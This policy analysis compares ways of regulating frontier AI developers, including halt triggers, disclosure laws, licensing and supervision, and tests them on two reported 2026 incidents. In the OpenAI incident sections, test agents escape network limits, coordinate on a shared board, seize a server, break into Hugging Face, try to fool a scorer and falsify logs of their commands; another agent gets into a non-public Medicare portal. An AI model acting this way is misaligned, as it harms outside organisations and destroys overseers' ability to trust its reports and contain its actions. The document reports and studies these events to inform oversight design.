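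The Act would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Courts would probably take that limit seriously, since in 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills partly because Congress had considered and rejected giving him such a power. But the limit covers only restrictions imposed for that reason, so an official who cited a lesser national security concern could still use export controls. The government might therefore have to follow a stricter procedure for a grave danger than for a modest one. Anthropic's draft, as reported, closes this gap by barring every other agency from suspending a model for any reason, which could leave the government unable to respond to a serious danger that falls short of imminent catastrophic risk.

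### Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

Officials who have the power to stop a company may not use it in time. Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, went through years of scandals and losses before the government arranged its sale to UBS in March 2023. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, reviewed its own record that December. From 2018 to 2022 it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and listed 382 points needing action, 113 of them high or critical risks. It had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012.

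FINMA concluded that the bank's management had failed to fix the problems and asked parliament for more powers, including the power to fine. A parliamentary inquiry a year later also put the main blame on management, but criticised FINMA for granting the bank extensive relief from its capital requirements in 2017. More powers might have helped FINMA, but the relief had also weakened one of its strongest existing tools.

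Silicon Valley Bank failed in the same month as Credit Suisse. Its assets had roughly tripled in two years, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. According to the Federal Reserve's April review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In August 2022 examiners had started work on an informal agreement to make the bank correct its weaknesses, but they hadn't finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

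Examiners told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Each delay could look reasonable because the bank was still making money, and another month might bring better evidence or the repairs the bank had promised. An official who intervenes has to defend immediate, visible harm, and if the intervention works, nobody sees the failure it prevented.

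Officials can hesitate to order a halt even when they have a numerical estimate of the risk. After the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the aircraft's software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and a second one crashed about three months after the analysis.

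An official deciding whether to halt an AI model would face the same pressures with less evidence. Halting a leading model could interrupt work at thousands of businesses and erase billions in market value in a day. The developer would probably promise a fix by the end of the week, and the official would have to decide whether to wait for it.

### Triggers fixed in advance

Congress tried to limit this kind of hesitation in 1991, after regulators had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open at great cost to taxpayers. Under prompt corrective action, a bank's measured capital determines what its regulator must do. One of the measures is the leverage ratio, which is roughly capital divided by assets:

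| Capital as a share of assets | Category | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | Well capitalised | None |
| 4% to 5% | Adequately capitalised | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| 3% to 4% | Undercapitalised | Plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth and dividends |
| 2% to 3% | Significantly undercapitalised | Regulator must take further action, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
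| 2% or less (on a slightly different measure) | Critically undercapitalised | Regulator generally has 90 days to close the bank or justify another course |

A bank with $100 billion in assets and $4.5 billion in capital has a capital ratio of 4.5%. If it loses $1 billion, the ratio falls to about 3.5%, and the bank must limit its growth and produce a plan. If it loses another $2 billion, the ratio falls to about 1.5%, and the regulator must start closing the bank or explain why not. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the managers are incompetent or predict when depositors will flee.

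The system works only as well as its measure of a bank's health. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until shortly before it failed, because its capital ratio excluded about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. Credit Suisse also met its capital requirements before it collapsed. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis, in part because capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble.

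Stock exchanges have a simpler version. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention it as an example of a stop rule written while everyone was calm. American markets pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close for the rest of the day. An unnecessary halt does little harm, so nobody needs to be certain that one is needed before it begins.

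AI has no measurement as good as a bank's capital ratio, let alone a share price. Some candidates are better than others:

| Possible trigger | Could an outsider check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, from chip and utilisation records | Says little about how dangerous a model is |
| Score on an official test of dangerous capabilities | Yes, if officials run the test | Nobody knows which score makes a catastrophe likely |
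| Share of changes to training software that no person reviewed | Yes, with access to the logs | Companies could count changes differently |
| Theft of weights or escape from a test environment | Sometimes; the developer usually knows first | Comes after a safeguard has failed |
| Failure to stop a model in a shutdown drill | Yes, by watching | Shows lack of control, not how dangerous the model is |

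None of these could justify an automatic halt to all of a developer's work, but they could trigger smaller steps. For example, a company that failed a shutdown drill might have to keep its agents off the internet until it passed. If a model escaped from its test environment, the company might have to suspend similar tests for two weeks and let an outside team examine the logs. The developer would know the consequences beforehand, and they would apply automatically unless an official had a reason to waive them.

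The FRONTIER Act contains the beginnings of such a system. If the Secretary has published methods for judging catastrophic risk, the Secretary must apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding that supports a final order. But Section 8 sets no date for publishing these methods, and the Secretary would not have to act even if the assessment produced a very bad result.

### A high trigger or a free hand

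Whether a trigger is too high depends on what a mistaken halt would cost. If a halt would certainly prevent a disaster, it is worth ordering when

probability of the disaster × loss from the disaster > cost of the halt

If stopping a model for 45 days costs $4 billion and the disaster would cost $200 billion, the halt is worthwhile when the disaster is more than 2% likely. A judge who required the disaster to be more likely than not would allow the halt only above 50%. The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify a probability and, as far as reports show, neither does Anthropic's draft, so courts could apply either threshold. Congress could tell courts to weigh the size of the possible harm along with its likelihood.

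A low threshold for ordering a halt makes the power easier to misuse. When Commerce sent its June directive, Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration, which had banned it from the Pentagon in February. Nobody has shown that the dispute influenced the directive. But without published reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the directive was a security decision or retaliation, and other companies could reasonably conclude that annoying the government was risky.

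Misuse of halt orders is easier to fix with procedure than with a higher threshold for issuing them. Requiring a written basis, notice to Congress and a quick court hearing makes a bad order harder to defend without preventing a justified one. The FRONTIER Act requires the first two but delays the court hearing. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally lasts no more than 14 days, with one extension of the same length for good cause. Congress could let the Secretary halt a model for a similar period without a judge's approval, on evidence of serious danger short of an imminent catastrophe, and require approval for anything longer. Under that rule, the Secretary could still act on the Monday in the hospital example, and Anthropic would have had either a judge's ruling or its models back before the end of June.

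## The four routes compared, and tested on two incidents of 2026

The fullest academic comparison of these routes, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), predates the laws now in force. It compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways of regulating AI in the United States. Its main conclusions had already appeared in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023).

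They judged each proposal by whether it was technically and institutionally feasible. A rule is technically feasible if somebody knows how to do what it demands, such as measuring whether a model is safe. It is institutionally feasible if an institution has the staff, expertise and legal power to run it. They also asked whether a rule would reduce the harm that prompted it, and what other public goals it might damage.

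The brief found problems with all four. Licensing, for example, would need a dedicated agency, criteria for who may apply and standards for testing models before sale. Setting these up would take "months, if not years", according to the brief. At worst, licensing could make the public less safe by hindering useful safety research, and leave the market to a few rich companies. The brief added that many of these objections also apply to the other three.

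State laws have since made part of the brief outdated. California has a disclosure law in force, and New York and Illinois will begin registering developers in January. All three states addressed the worry about small firms by limiting the heaviest duties to companies with large revenues. The brief's doubts about standards have held up much better. Three years later, the United States still has no licensing agency for AI and no agreed test that a frontier model must pass. Illinois will require audits without specifying what a good safety framework contains.

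The Stanford comparison covers neither agreements among companies nor a supervisor with standing access. It also treats registration and auditing as separate regimes, although a government can add either to any of the four routes.

### Who would know, check and act

For each of the five claims, the table below shows who besides the developer would know, who could check, and who could act. The disclosure row follows the laws of California and New York. The licensing row follows the plan in *Certified Safe*, with an added licence for internal use, and the last row assumes powers like a bank supervisor's. These last two rows are inference, because no American body has such powers over AI developers.

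| Route | Training compute | Kind of training | Safety tests | Internal deployment | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-led coordination | Know: evaluators, if shown. Check: evaluators, from company records. Act: developer | Know: evaluators, if shown. Check: evaluators, from company records. Act: developer | Know: evaluators; public, in part. Check: evaluators. Act: developer | Know: embedded evaluators. Check: the same people. Act: developer | Know: whoever the developer tells. Check: victims and invited investigators. Act: developer |
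| Mandatory disclosure | Know: nobody. Check: outsiders, roughly, from chips and power. Act: attorney general, if a covered developer doesn't file | Know: nobody. Check: nobody. Act: attorney general, if the framework made a promise about it | Know: public, in summary. Check: outsiders, on released models. Act: attorney general, over false claims or a broken framework | Know: state office, in summary. Check: nobody routinely. Act: attorney general, on the same grounds | Know: state office, if the event meets a narrow definition. Check: victims, if they notice. Act: attorney general, over a missing report |
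| Licensing | Know: agency, before the run. Check: agency, from records. Act: agency can refuse or pause the run | Know: agency, from the application. Check: agency, by testing saved copies. Act: agency can pause the run | Know: agency. Check: agency repeats a sample. Act: agency can refuse release | Know: agency, from the application. Check: inspectors, on visits. Act: agency can suspend the licence | Know: agency, once told. Check: inspectors. Act: agency can suspend the licence |
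| Public supervisor | Know: supervisor. Check: supervisor, from live records. Act: supervisor can limit compute | Know: supervisor, if it looks. Check: supervisor, from training tasks and scores. Act: supervisor can order changes | Know: supervisor. Check: supervisor sets or repeats tests. Act: supervisor can order safeguards | Know: supervisor. Check: supervisor, from logs. Act: supervisor can restrict use | Know: supervisor, from alerts. Check: supervisor. Act: supervisor can suspend the activity involved |

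Disclosure does worst on the kind of training a company uses, because nobody outside the company learns about it or can ask follow-up questions. On internal deployment, the state office gets a summary but has no routine way to compare it with the company's logs.

Embedded evaluators can know more than a state office does. METR's team at Anthropic can see internal systems that California officials have no right to access, but Anthropic still decides what to do about an alarming finding.

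Licensing is strongest on compute and safety tests, because a company must satisfy the agency about both to get approval. A supervisor's main advantage is on internal use and incidents (the last two columns), because these occur between applications.

Nearly every cell also assumes that the developer knows the answer and that someone else only needs to obtain it. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until days or weeks later.

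### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never meant to release could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone, cut off from the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
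|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training runs try to get around their network limits, leave notes for one another on a shared software server, and reach the internet | An internal team, around 26 May |
| 26 June–4 July | Agents in a cybersecurity test take administrator control of the server | On-call staff, after an alert on 27 June; they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the server offline and adds protections | Responders find the takeover; leaders responsible for incident response miss the significance of the agents' messages |
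| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents reach the internet again the next day | OpenAI dates its detection to 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which discloses an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates, connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face on the 20th and announces it on the 21st | The public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the report as showing that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

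California's SB 53, the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, judging by its text. The break-in injured nobody, so it did not qualify as a loss of control. The category for models that deceive their developer is a closer fit, because the agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The public also can't tell whether the prototype was above the compute threshold, or whether OpenAI filed a report anyway.

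It is unclear whether the European Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches covers a prototype that was never on the market. If it does, and the five days began on 20 July, the report was due on 25 July, four days after OpenAI made the incident public. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for missing the deadline.

### What each route might have changed

If a law had required developers to report any escape from a test environment, whether or not it hurt someone, the deadline would have depended on when staff recognised that they had something to report. This table applies New York's 72-hour limit and California's 15-day limit to three hypothetical starting points.

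| Clock starts | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: first alert | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: takeover of the server found | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: link to Hugging Face found | 23 July | 4 August |

With a 72-hour deadline, an official would have received a report on either of the first two events before the attack began on 11 July. With a 15-day deadline, the first report would have been due in the middle of the attack and the second a week after it ended. The shorter deadline could therefore have mattered, but only if the official had understood the report. A report on the June alert would presumably have included the judgement of OpenAI's on-call staff that the test could continue.

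An annual audit might have helped before May. OpenAI had deliberately given many research jobs the same credentials for the shared server, and a competent security auditor could have asked what would happen if an agent misused them. The auditor would probably not have found the server's software flaws, at least one of which was previously unknown. An auditor could also have compared internal tests with OpenAI's public products. OpenAI concluded in its report that its production monitoring would have flagged the attack as unsafe. After July, an auditor could have established whether OpenAI broke its own framework by leaving the test running on 27 June, though perhaps months later and only if the framework covered the point.

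A licence to release models would have revealed nothing, because OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype. A licence to train could have revealed more, because the first escapes happened during training in May, and the licence could have required OpenAI to report unexpected behaviour and explain it before continuing.

A supervisor's best opportunity to intervene came between 5 and 7 July, after OpenAI found that agents had taken over a server inside its research network and before it resumed testing. A supervisor who received serious security alerts could have insisted that somebody read the agents' messages first. This would have been a far smaller step than halting a model under an emergency order, and it might have prevented the attack. But this argument assumes that the supervisor's staff would have understood what OpenAI's own leaders missed.

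Once the agents were communicating again, events moved too fast for any of these bodies to respond. The main message board appeared on the evening of 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours, and the attack on Hugging Face began on the 11th. Only automatic controls inside the company could have worked at that speed. A public body could require such controls and test them beforehand, but its officials could not substitute for them.

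### Investigators by invitation

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the incident while its own inquiry was still under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. That was too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

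They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks because the benchmark included some flaws nobody could exploit. These agents looked for a general way to trick the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. OpenAI could have reported all this alone, but readers would have had less reason to believe it.

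The investigation also found that in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it ran. The falsifications were small, and METR caught them. But an auditor who relies on developer logs may have to consider whether the model altered them, as well as whether the company did.

OpenAI's consent shaped what the investigators could do. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Other terms mattered more:

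- OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and METR concentrated on the days from 7 July;
- the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside the scope;
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although METR could say in its summary statement if something important was missing;
- METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations.

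OpenAI was also generous with access in some ways. The first visit was supposed to last two days, but after METR's team raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from redactions it noted.

The excluded subjects matter most for comparing the routes. Whether someone should have stopped the tests in May or June depends on what staff knew and how they decided, and the public has only OpenAI's account of both. METR also acknowledged that its team knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next incident. This affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The US National Transportation Safety Board doesn't face that problem when it investigates an air crash,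 because it needs no invitation from the airline.

METR has since called for broader investigations into whether particular training runs had taught the models to behave this way and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this work could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish basic facts sooner.

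### The Medicare portal

The second incident happened before the attack on Hugging Face but came to light later. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, make it possible to divide the delay into three parts. The dates are in Australian time, so the break-in falls on 19 June instead of 18 June.

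| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Nobody, by OpenAI's account |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI, whose security team had recorded the incident by 12 August |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and then other officials in stages; the Prime Minister's office heard on the last day |

OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search old records. It then emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident as low impact and took the portal offline. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office did not hear about the incident until 19 September.

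Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but now believed it should have shared partial information sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

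No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to send it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Australia's data-breach rules mainly put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed. It is less clear whether the break-in itself was a crime. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly.

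### Finding the break-in sooner

A reporting duty would have shortened only the middle period. If the deadlines had run from 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August and California's 15 days on 27 August, so Australia might have heard 26 or 14 days earlier. That estimate is generous, because neither state's definition seems to cover a break-in that injured nobody. The report would also have gone to an office in Albany or Sacramento, and neither law requires a developer to notify an organisation attacked by its model. A useful reporting rule would require developers to notify the victim as well as the regulator, through a channel that somebody monitors.

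A report to government also does not guarantee that the public will hear about an incident. On 18 September the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. He may have wanted time to fix the portal, but officials also have reasons to avoid embarrassment.

Shortening the first 54 days would have required someone to search the records sooner, which is a large task. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Its review covered billions of runs, and the company said the work was using about 7,000 chips and costing more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the $100 million a year that the June draft of the federal bill would have authorised for CAISI would last less than 200 days.

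Random checks by an auditor would not have been a substitute. If a billion runs include 100 break-ins, an auditor who reads a million runs chosen at random has only about a 10% chance of finding even one. It would make more sense for the auditor to test the company's own search, which could be done by planting 50 imitation break-ins in the records and counting how many the company finds. Such a test before June might have shown that OpenAI wasn't looking for break-ins in its training and testing records, but none of the audit laws or bills specifically requires one.

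A release licence would not have covered this incident either, because the agent was internal. A licence for internal use could have required continuous monitoring. An American supervisor with access to OpenAI's systems could have known by 12 August and told Canberra that day, but probably no earlier unless it had already made the company search. An Australian supervisor would have been in a weaker position because the records were in the United States. The Australian government is encouraging companies to train models in the country partly because it expects this to give officials more access and influence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

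None of these arrangements would likely have stopped the agent on 19 June. According to the documents, the whole episode took place at around 4 to 5 a.m., and the flaw was in the government's own portal. Better security on the portal, or an alarm at OpenAI, could have prevented it.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time while it trains and tests them, and it alerted the New South Wales government to another break-in within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is a large improvement on 83 days. OpenAI made the change after a public scandal and without a legal order, so it could weaken the monitoring without asking anyone.

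Australia plans to make some of this compulsory. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a new regulator, which could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The bill is due in 2027, and the details remain open. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review only recommends that officials consider time limits for reporting, which creates no duty by itself. The review also recommends considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Such an offence could cover the 54 days, which a reporting deadline cannot, because a company that never searched its records would have to explain why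 that was reasonable.
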